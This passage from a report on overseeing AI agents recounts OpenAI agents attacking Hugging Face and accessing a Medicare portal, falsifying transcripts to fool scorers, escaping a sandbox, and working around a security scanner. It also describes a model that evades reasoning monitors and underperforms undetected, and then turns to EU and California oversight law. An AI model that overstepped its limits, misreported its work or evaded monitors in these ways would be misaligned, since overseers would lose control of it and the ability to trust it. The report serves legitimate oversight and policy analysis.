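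OpenAI took much longer to discover another case. On 18 June, its agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August and notified the government on 10 September.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees the message board (about 26 May) | Attack on Hugging Face begins (11 July) | About 46 |
| On-call staff let the run continue (27 June) | Attack begins | 14 |
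| Attack begins | Hugging Face discloses it (16 July) | 5 |
| Attack begins | OpenAI links it to its own agents (20 July) | 9 |
| Medicare access (18 June) | OpenAI discovers it (August) | 44 to 74 |
| Medicare access | OpenAI notifies the government (10 September) | 84 |

The agents' speed explains only some of these delays. In the Medicare case, between 10 and 40 of the 84 days passed after OpenAI had discovered the access.

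Review could not have prevented either event, because it began after the agents had acted. The attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days when the alert came on 19 July. Review can still limit the damage. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Quick review can also prevent the next incident. If OpenAI had discovered the Medicare access within three weeks, it would have had another reason to stop the tests before 11 July.

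People alone cannot realistically review records quickly at this scale. Someone who spent ten seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files would need eight days without a break, longer than the agents took to produce them. METR's team used AI agents for much of the reading, though it describes them as often unreliable. The records themselves were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, in an attempt to deceive the scorer.

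### Ordinary steps that add up to a leak

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, describes an earlier, related problem with a model built to work by itself for very long periods. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which said to post them to GitHub, a code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

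In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model worked around the scanner in several steps. OpenAI concluded that each step in a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome, as with the lost contracts.

A monitor can learn much more from a whole sequence of actions than from one step. In an invented example, an agent has to draw up a seating plan for a company dinner. It opens the staff database to find the names, exports the table to a spreadsheet, saves it in a new folder, and lets anyone with the link read the folder so that the caterer can see the plan. Each step is common in office work, but the exported table has a salary column, so together the steps let anyone with the link see everyone's pay.

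Suppose each of the four steps occurs in 10% of harmless sessions and in 60% of sessions that leak data, and one session in 10,000 is a leak. Observing one step multiplies the odds of a leak by six, which raises the probability to only 0.06%. If the steps are independent within each kind of session, observing all four multiplies the odds by 6⁴ = 1,296 and raises the probability to about 11%. The real increase would be smaller because the steps are not independent, since anyone who exports a table will probably save it somewhere.

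The example also shows why it is hard to intervene in time. After three steps, the probability of a leak at the fourth is about 2%, so a monitor that pauses the session then will interrupt 46 harmless sessions for every leak it catches. If the monitor waits for the fourth step, it has to hold that step back while it decides, or it can only report the leak afterward.

After the incidents with the long-horizon model, OpenAI suspended internal access and built a monitor that reviews the agent's whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who examines the session and decides whether the work should continue. Like auto mode in Claude Code, this should spare users most approval requests, but they may have to understand many hours of work before answering the few that remain. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect what the agent has done.

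OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions than before, but OpenAI gives no numbers. OpenAI rated every missed action as low in severity, including a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to stop on the machine. That command did no harm only because it timed out, and its rating might have been higher if it had been based on what the command could have done.

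### Monitoring what agents write as they reason

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called a chain of thought, can reveal an intention before the model acts on it. In July, some of the agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised. OpenAI already had AI monitors reading the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but the monitors did not run on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

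That claim is plausible but untested. OpenAI used lessons from the attack to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the monitors may do less well on an incident that looks different. People also have to act on a warning, as the alert of 27 June showed.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a wider system. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every piece of text it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the reasoning, the actions and the whole sequence. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring adds roughly 20%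 to the computing cost of the work it covers.

The pause rule makes stopping the default, as a mismatched code does in nuclear command, and it would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June. But if both steps take as long as the targets allow, an hour passes before anyone pauses the agents. In July, the agents posted an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour. An hour is much better than nine days, but it may be too long if the harmful step comes early.

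This kind of monitoring also depends on the agent's reasoning revealing what it is doing. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, is harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed.

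According to OpenAI, the evidence that Astra could evade the monitors comes largely from tests in which the company instructed it to do so, and in other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

These qualifications are reasonable, but some evidence points to a problem even without such an instruction. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's more detailed safety document, which describes an evaluation where simply telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's work with tools, so the model may often be able to infer that a monitor is present. The Stack reported that Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said he was "deeply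 worried" by the trend and that this kind of monitoring currently has no good substitute.

The decline also complicates OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. If the monitor relied on written reasoning and its detection rate fell from 90% to 60%, the flags would fall by a third with no change in behaviour. Detection would have to halve to explain the whole difference, so the improvement is probably real but may be smaller than it looks.

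Researchers disagree about the role of Astra's design. Fortune (2026) reported that some of Astra's reasoning is not in natural language, so people cannot read it directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues said that earlier coverage of the design had caused undue alarm.

### Pauses in training and the call for safety cases

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI temporarily stopped its most advanced models from doing research that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. In September, another research model gained limited internet access because of a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training of its most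 capable models again.

OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model was not always honest about what it had done and would press ahead with a task without asking the user for permission. She was speaking in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. An agent like this would leave the user without a say in the decision or an accurate account of what happened. People found this problem in testing and acted before release, whereas the pauses in training came after agents had already escaped their limits.

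On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. People would then have to make a decision before the run, when they have time to examine the evidence. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

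The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the proposed practices. Developers would store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, which addresses the falsified records. A serious alert would automatically pause the run, so less would depend on the judgement of whoever is on call. The automatic graders that reward a model during training would not see its written reasoning, because the model could otherwise learn to write reasoning that scores well and hides its real plan.

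OpenAI accidentally broke this last rule by letting graders see the reasoning of some of its recent models during training, as Anthropic had also done. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. The agents' habit of leaving notes for one another began in training, so a good safety case might have caught it there. But they attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the long-horizon model misbehaved in internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a broader arrangement. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before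 release. Frontier training has no live internet access, and OpenAI monitors all internal use of frontier models with tools. The company's own Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### What outsiders have been able to check

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before that, it had teams of its own agents try to break out of the new environment. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. The findings listed in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* include new routes to the internet and communication between supposedly isolated tasks.

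On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, though that number alone does not show how many of the cases were serious.

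The public account of who knew what before the attack comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR's team spent six days at the company and did not examine the May incidents or OpenAI's own investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that the team could examine the period from 7 to 13 July. METR says the period formally began on 26 June, although nearly all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the team's report, but METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

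OpenAI is still reviewing why the sighting in late May did not lead to action. METR wants independent investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's remedies address the cause. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that such a full investigation could take weeks or months.

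## Legal duties of human oversight, applied to chains of decisions

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI largely decided for itself which safeguards its agents needed. In some fields, legislators have made human oversight compulsory. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is one of the most detailed such requirements, and sets out what the people overseeing an AI system must be able to do.

Article 14 covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These are safety components of certain regulated products, some of the products themselves, and systems meant for use in eight areas listed in Annex III, such as education, employment and the administration of justice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies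 an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but not an ordinary coding agent. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so Article 14 would not cover most of the agents in the earlier cases.

The duties do not apply yet. An amendment to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. Many of the high-risk duties were due to start a few days later, but they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the areas in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

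### A hiring chain under Article 14

Suppose 400 people apply for a job. One agent gathers their CVs, certificates and references into a table. A second agent ranks the applicants and sends the top ten profiles to a manager, who reads them and approves the list. The system then emails a rejection to the other 390. One of them has exactly the right experience, but the first agent could not open the file in which her former employer confirmed it, so it left the experience field blank. The second agent treated the blank as no experience and ranked her 212th.

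The amended text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers (the companies that develop such systems) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out.

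The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do:

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What this means for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | She needs to know that a missing file can count as missing experience |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | A warning on her screen might be enough |
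| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She needs to know what the ranking measures |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can reject any of the ten, but does not know whom to bring back |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can stop the agents, but cannot unsend an email |

The provider must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do these things. This wording does not require anyone to approve each output, or even to use these abilities. Article 26 separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The two articles cover power, access to the facts and part of fitness to judge. Neither covers intention, such as whether a manager who has to fill the post by Friday wants to look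 for mistakes.

Clause (b) mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a law, but it only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. A provider might try to satisfy this with a training slide, and someone who knows about the bias can still give in to it. Awareness also would not help the manager find the applicant ranked 212th, because her profile is not on the list.

The fifth paragraph, which covers remote biometric identification such as matching a face in a crowd with a database, is much stricter. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only approval gate that Article 14 itself requires, and it resembles the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. But the two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator,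 according to a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. It therefore matters a great deal that they verify the match separately, because a second person who only checks that the first has signed adds very little.

EU or national law can waive the requirement for a second check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas may lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception can remove the second check where mistakes are especially harmful.

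### Where the decision was made

Article 14 does not determine whether the manager or the ranking agent rejected the 390 applicants, but the answer matters under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR's Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The recitals give the example of online recruiting without any human intervention. At first sight, the manager's approval takes the hiring chain outside this rule.

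The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that argument much harder to sustain in *OQ v Land Hessen*, its first interpretation of Article 22, on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data and wanted some of it erased because she thought it was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

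The German court hearing the case saw a gap in protection. If the lender alone had made an automated decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score. The lender would have to explain it but couldn't, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the scoring agency's clients give the score a "determining role" in granting credit (CJEU press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score*, a law firm's commentary, describes the test as whether the client "draws strongly" on the score. Such decisions are prohibited unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is contract or consent,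 the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

This reasoning suggests that the system in the hiring chain rejected the 390 applicants when it ranked them. The manager decided only about the ten people she read about, who were selected by the ranking. Nannini and colleagues also list Article 22 among the rules that recruitment agents trigger. The comparison is not exact, because SCHUFA was a separate company, while an employer may run both agents itself. The gap in protection would then be smaller, since the employer would hold the information that an applicant needs.

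But the mistake began before the ranking, when the first agent left a field blank, which lost the applicant her place. A blank field is harder to describe as a decision about her than a score is. The judgment could still help her in practice, because if the ranking is the automated decision, she can ask for meaningful information about its logic and challenge the result. If the explanation mentioned her lack of experience, she would know that something had gone wrong earlier.

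It may be hard to prove that a ranking had a determining role. A manager who always accepts the top ten may be relying on the ranking, or may agree with it after careful thought. Similarly, we cannot tell from a 97% approval rate whether developers read Claude Code's requests. An employer could test the manager's review by occasionally placing a few lower-ranked applicants on the list without marking them. If the manager approves them as readily as the others, the ranking probably has a determining role.

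*The Digital Omnibus*, an article by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text omitted a proposal to weaken Article 22. The proposal belonged to a wider package of changes to EU digital law and was separate from the amendment that postponed the AI Act's duties.

### What a signature is worth in California

California has dealt with the nominal human decision-maker more directly. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, but may rely on one *primarily* if a person corroborates the decision. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* described the new laws more strictly, as banning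 employers from relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

The Act would not apply to the 400 job applicants. Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that also covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. A similar chain can end in a dismissal, though. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that reads timecards and identifies an employee as chronically absent. If a person then checks the employee's file and finds that the absences were protected leave, the employer may not use the system's output to dismiss the employee.

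If a manager signs the dismissal without looking at anything, the employer might be able to argue that it did not rely solely on the system, but the signature would not satisfy the duty to corroborate. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed the decision. On request, it must describe the employee's data that the system used.

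The weakness is that the reviewer may use the data that went into the system as corroboration, as well as personnel files, managers' evaluations or interviews with witnesses. Someone who only rereads the timecards will confirm that the employee was absent but learn nothing about the leave. An earlier version of the bill, analysed in the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), required an independent investigation. Restoring that requirement, or at least requiring one source that the system did not use, would make the reviewer more likely to discover what the system left out.

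The rules on proof favour the employee. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely on the system primarily, or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. An employer without records of the review will find this difficult. The Act does not define "primarily", so many disputes will probably be about what that word means. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which may be less than the cost of a day's investigation, but courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees.

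### What Article 14 lacks for agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 of the AI Act was written for systems unlike AI agents. In their view, the Act tacitly assumes that companies can define a system's limits when they deploy it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each participant has a clear role. But an agent adapts as it works and may combine one company's model with another's tools. They consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to run with little human involvement.

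Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic about the framework. They think its principles already cover agents, and that providers mainly lack guidance on how to apply them. By early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and a technical standard that covers human oversight was still a confidential draft. But they too conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently satisfy the Act if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They also warn that reinforcement learning could produce agents that evade oversight.

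The hiring chain shows a gap that better guidance might not close. Clauses (c) and (d) of Article 14 refer to the system's "output". If a provider sells both agents as one system, the output is most naturally read as the list of ten, and it isn't clear that anybody has to be able to interpret the table one agent passes to the other. If they are separate systems, the table is the first agent's output and somebody should be able to oversee it. But the Act as adopted in 2024 exempted some systems that only prepare material for an assessment, unless they profile people. The provider of the first agent might claim this exemption, even though that agent made the error.

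A better-drafted duty could apply to the whole chain, whoever supplied its parts. It could require the system to keep each intermediate result that affects a person, and to show the overseer any gaps. The manager would not have to read 400 records. If the system showed her that 12 applicants had files that could not be opened, she would have a reason to check those 12.

The stop button in clause (e) causes a different problem. A factory machine may be in a safe state once it stops moving, but if the manager stops the hiring agents after they have sent 200 of the 390 rejections, the other applicants are still waiting and some of the 200 may already have accepted other jobs. Clause (d) allows her to reverse the ranking, but doing so does not undo the effects of the rejections already sent.

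The law could therefore require a delay before actions that are hard to undo. If the system held rejections for two days, the manager could still correct the list without contacting anyone. The delay would cause the employer little trouble in hiring, where most applicants wait weeks anyway, but it could make an agent useless for work that has to happen quickly.

### Choosing where people intervene

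Researchers and officials from 13 countries addressed the same problem in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a document on AI safety that followed a meeting in May. A companion report (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Principle 10, on human oversight, states that because people cannot approve every action in a long chain, they should make decisions at defined intervention points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

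The principle combines approval gates with live monitoring, batch review of actions and AI-assisted oversight. It also makes the operator of the software that coordinates several agents responsible for coherent oversight of the whole chain. In the hiring example, the employer or its supplier would have to examine gathering and ranking together. The principle is not legally binding, but governments have begun to adopt similar ideas. Singapore's framework for agents calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, triggered by high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour or limits set by the user.

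Batch review suits the 390 rejected applicants. At three minutes each, reading all 400 applications would take a reviewer 20 hours, while reading a random sample of 40 rejected ones would take two. If 20 of the 390 rejections were mistakes, the sample would have about an 89% chance of including at least one. If only four were mistakes, the chance would fall to about 35%. A sample can therefore reveal a common fault quickly, but a rare one may take several rounds of hiring to find. The reviewer would also have to work from the original files, because the agent's table leaves out whatever the agent missed.

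Principle 10 would relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This "graduated autonomy" is sensible, but it takes a lot of evidence to show that serious errors are rare. If an agent completes n independent tasks without a serious error, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its error rate is roughly 3/n. After 300 clean tasks, the true rate could still be 1%. To support a claim that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000, an organisation would need about 3,000 clean tasks, each checked well enough to have caught a serious error. If a new version of the model behaves differently, part of the count has to start again.

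Recruitment data are also incomplete, because an employer finds out how well the people it hires perform but rarely learns anything about those it rejects. An agent that keeps rejecting good applicants may therefore appear reliable. An employer should extend an agent's autonomy only after checking a sample of the applicants the agent rejected.

In the United States, the standards body NIST has treated agents largely as a security problem. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published work in 2025 on testing whether attackers can hijack agents, and later asked companies how to make agents secure. Bengio and colleagues report that Microsoft, in its response, wanted agents to refer only uncertain or higher-impact actions to people. Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit it by flooding reviewers with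 requests or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

These responses come from companies that sell agents and would benefit from fewer approval requests. The evidence from coding supports their claims about approval fatigue, but it does not show that companies will choose the right actions to refer to a person. An agent that is wrong but confident will also not ask a person to check its decision. A standard that adopted Microsoft's suggestion should therefore list some actions that must always be referred to a person, however confident the agent is.

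### When an oversight rule protects the system

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks oversight rules can do harm. In 2022 he reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies give a false sense of security and make flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision, even if the official rarely changes anything. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review their case.

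The AI Act partly avoids this criticism because human oversight is only one of its requirements for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, oversight is meant in particular for risks that persist after the other requirements have been applied. The effect of oversight on legitimacy will depend heavily on how authorities test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight is effective. The hiring system would pass a checklist that checked whether the manager had been trained and whether her screen had an override button, but it would still reject the applicant ranked 212th.

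A stronger duty would require the deployer to measure what its overseers catch. The deployer could add fictional applicants with strong qualifications and damaged files, then count how many the manager recovers. Anthropic's study with planted commands shows that such tests are possible. If the overseers missed most of the errors, the deployer could no longer cite human oversight as a safeguard until it had changed the system or the overseers' job. Small employers could not afford many experiments, so providers might have to run them, preferably with real managers under normal time pressure.

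Even this would answer only part of Green's criticism. If a ranking does not predict who will do the job well, a more careful reviewer does not make it worth using. Legislators need to address whether the ranking predicts job performance before they decide who should oversee the system.

An oversight rule can also put the overseer in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where a person absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisations behind it. The Navy's treatment of the crew of the USS John S. McCain fits this description. The hiring manager could end up in the same position, because her name is on the approved list and she therefore appears to have rejected an applicant whose profile she never saw.

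Both laws place their main duties on organisations rather than on the individual reviewer, which is a good start. California requires the employer to prove that it complied. But an employer that loses a case can still discipline its reviewer, and the written notice may lead employees to blame whoever "corroborated" the decision.

A better-drafted duty could make responsibility depend on what the reviewer was able to do. The deployer would record what the reviewer saw, how much time they had and which options the system offered. The deployer could not blame the reviewer for missing a fact they were not shown or for failing to stop an action they had no time to stop. The law could also protect reviewers from retaliation when they refuse an approval. Reviewers would remain responsible for errors they could have caught, and deployers would have a reason to show them more than the agent's final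 list.

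## A proposal to redesign the reviewer's work

The EU's AI Act requires organisations to choose competent people to oversee high-risk systems, but people can lose that competence while doing the job. Mitchell and Ghosh of Hugging Face and Passi of the research institute Data & Society argue in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing AI agents has this effect. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They want developers and deployers to give the reviewer's needs as much weight as the agent's capabilities.

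### The irony of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) had described a similar problem four decades earlier in industrial plants, where operators watch an automatic process and take over when it fails. Designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal. But they have had less practice than before automation, because the machine does the routine work.

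Skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. An operator who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again, and may not know whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would never acquire.

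An operator also needs to know what the process is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding its significance and anticipating what may follow. Someone who takes over suddenly doesn't have it. A developer who receives an approval request at an agent's 140th step is in a similar position if they did not follow the first 139.

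Watching more closely is not a realistic solution. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them write a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and weighs more factors, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

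The comparison with AI agents is good but not exact. A plant operator has too little to look at, while a developer who answers 50 approval requests in an afternoon has too much, so half an hour is not a measured limit for reviewing agents. An agent is also harder to oversee in one respect, because a plant usually has a correct temperature or pressure, while the correct action for an agent often depends on what the user meant.

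### Evidence that reviewers get worse

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how people oversee agents. It found that developers who reviewed an agent's finished work settled for supervision that was good enough. They mostly skimmed the work, treating the plan as a guide to what the agent had done and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Passi is an author of both papers, so this is not fully independent support for the later one. The finding also doesn't show that using agents made the developers worse reviewers, since they may always have skimmed their colleagues' code.

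Mitchell and colleagues draw their evidence of decline mainly from other uses of AI. They cite an observational study of doctors who used AI in colonoscopies and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. These studies make it plausible that people lose skills they hand over to a machine. But an observational study cannot easily rule out other causes, and writing an essay with AI is different from checking an agent's actions.

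Mitchell and colleagues' evidence on long-term use of agents is thinner and includes a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post. It is well supported that people take shortcuts when they oversee agents, but the claim that this work makes them steadily worse at oversight is plausible but unproven. To test that claim directly, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months and measure how many known errors they caught. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on how reviewers' abilities change in different workplaces.

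### The approval feedback loop

Mitchell and colleagues also fear that poor oversight could affect the agents themselves:

1. Long periods of reviewing make people tired and passive.
2. They approve requests quickly, for example because the agent's reasons are fluent.
3. The developer counts each approval as a success and uses it to train the agent.
4. The agent learns to produce what people approve easily, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans.
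5. Reviewers find even less reason to look closely, and the cycle repeats.

Nobody has to intend this. It can happen whenever developers reward approval but really want correct actions that someone has examined properly.

An invented calculation shows how it might start. An agent can present a plan together with its doubts, or as a short, confident summary. Suppose alert reviewers approve 90% of the plans with doubts but only 80% of the summaries, because they send some back for missing details. Tired reviewers approve 85% of the plans with doubts and 97% of the summaries. If tired people carry out a share t of the reviews, the approval rates are:

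plan with doubts = 0.90 − 0.05t

confident summary = 0.80 + 0.17t

The summaries become more successful once t exceeds 0.10/0.22, or about 45%. Training on approval could therefore favour them even when slightly more than half the reviews come from alert people. A developer could avoid this by rewarding work that later proves correct, although correctness takes longer to establish than approval.

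The loop is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". The evidence on shortcuts supports the second step. For the third, they point out that developers commonly train language models on human feedback and evaluate agents partly by how often users disapprove, but this does not show that any developer trains an agent on clicks at approval gates. For the fourth, they cite research in which people preferred chatbots that agreed with them too readily. This shows how ratings can reward the wrong behaviour in a conversation, but not that agents' plans have changed in this way.

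Developers also train coding agents on results that software can check, which gives approval less influence. Mitchell and colleagues mention a shift towards feedback from AI models, but see it as another reason not to count on people to correct the system. They add that an agent might learn which failures people are likely to notice. In research they cite, agents hid failures by fabricating files or substituting sources. If an agent could predict what a reviewer would skip, it could hide problems there.

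### Changing when people see the agent's answer

Some remedies make reviewers think before they accept an answer. A reviewer could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which would keep the recommendation from becoming the starting point for their judgement. They could also choose whether and when to see the recommendation.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested both ideas with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. They chose each ingredient from a list of about ten. A simulated AI system helped most of them, but some of its suggestions were wrong. The experiment compared six arrangements:

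- One group had no AI help.
- Two groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also saw how confident the system was when it was uncertain.
- One group made a decision first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- One group saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- One group had to wait 30 seconds for it.

The last three arrangements, taken together, significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have decided better alone. The arrangements also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than people who don't, so they could do least for the reviewers who most need help.

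People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction might reject the design that works best. Claude Code users' efforts to avoid approval requests suggest that many would also switch such a design off if they could. An employer could forbid that, but should then use such designs sparingly. A 30-second delay on each of 50 daily requests would add 25 minutes to a developer's day, compared with two and a half minutes if it applied only to five important ones.

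The experiment involved short, separate decisions with little at stake, so it is only indirect evidence about agents. Nobody can work out 200 steps in advance to compare them with the agent's. But the manager who asked an agent to cut the storage bill could have listed, before opening its plan, the servers she expected to lose and the records the company had to keep. If the contracts had been on her list, she would have had a reason to ask where they were.

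### Fewer requests and larger units of work

Mitchell and colleagues treat expert attention as scarce and want to save it for decisions that need human judgement. The agent would stop before actions with serious consequences and might offer several options instead of one to accept or reject. This would give the reviewer a real choice, though the agent would still select the options.

For other work, the agent would finish a logical unit and present all the changes together. In the storage example, the manager would have seen the tag and the cancellation on the same page.

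But a batch review comes after the actions, and by then the hosting firm might have wiped the disks. An organisation therefore needs to review irreversible actions before the agent takes them and review the rest in batches afterwards. It also has to decide in advance which actions belong in each group, as it does with limits that work without a reviewer.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

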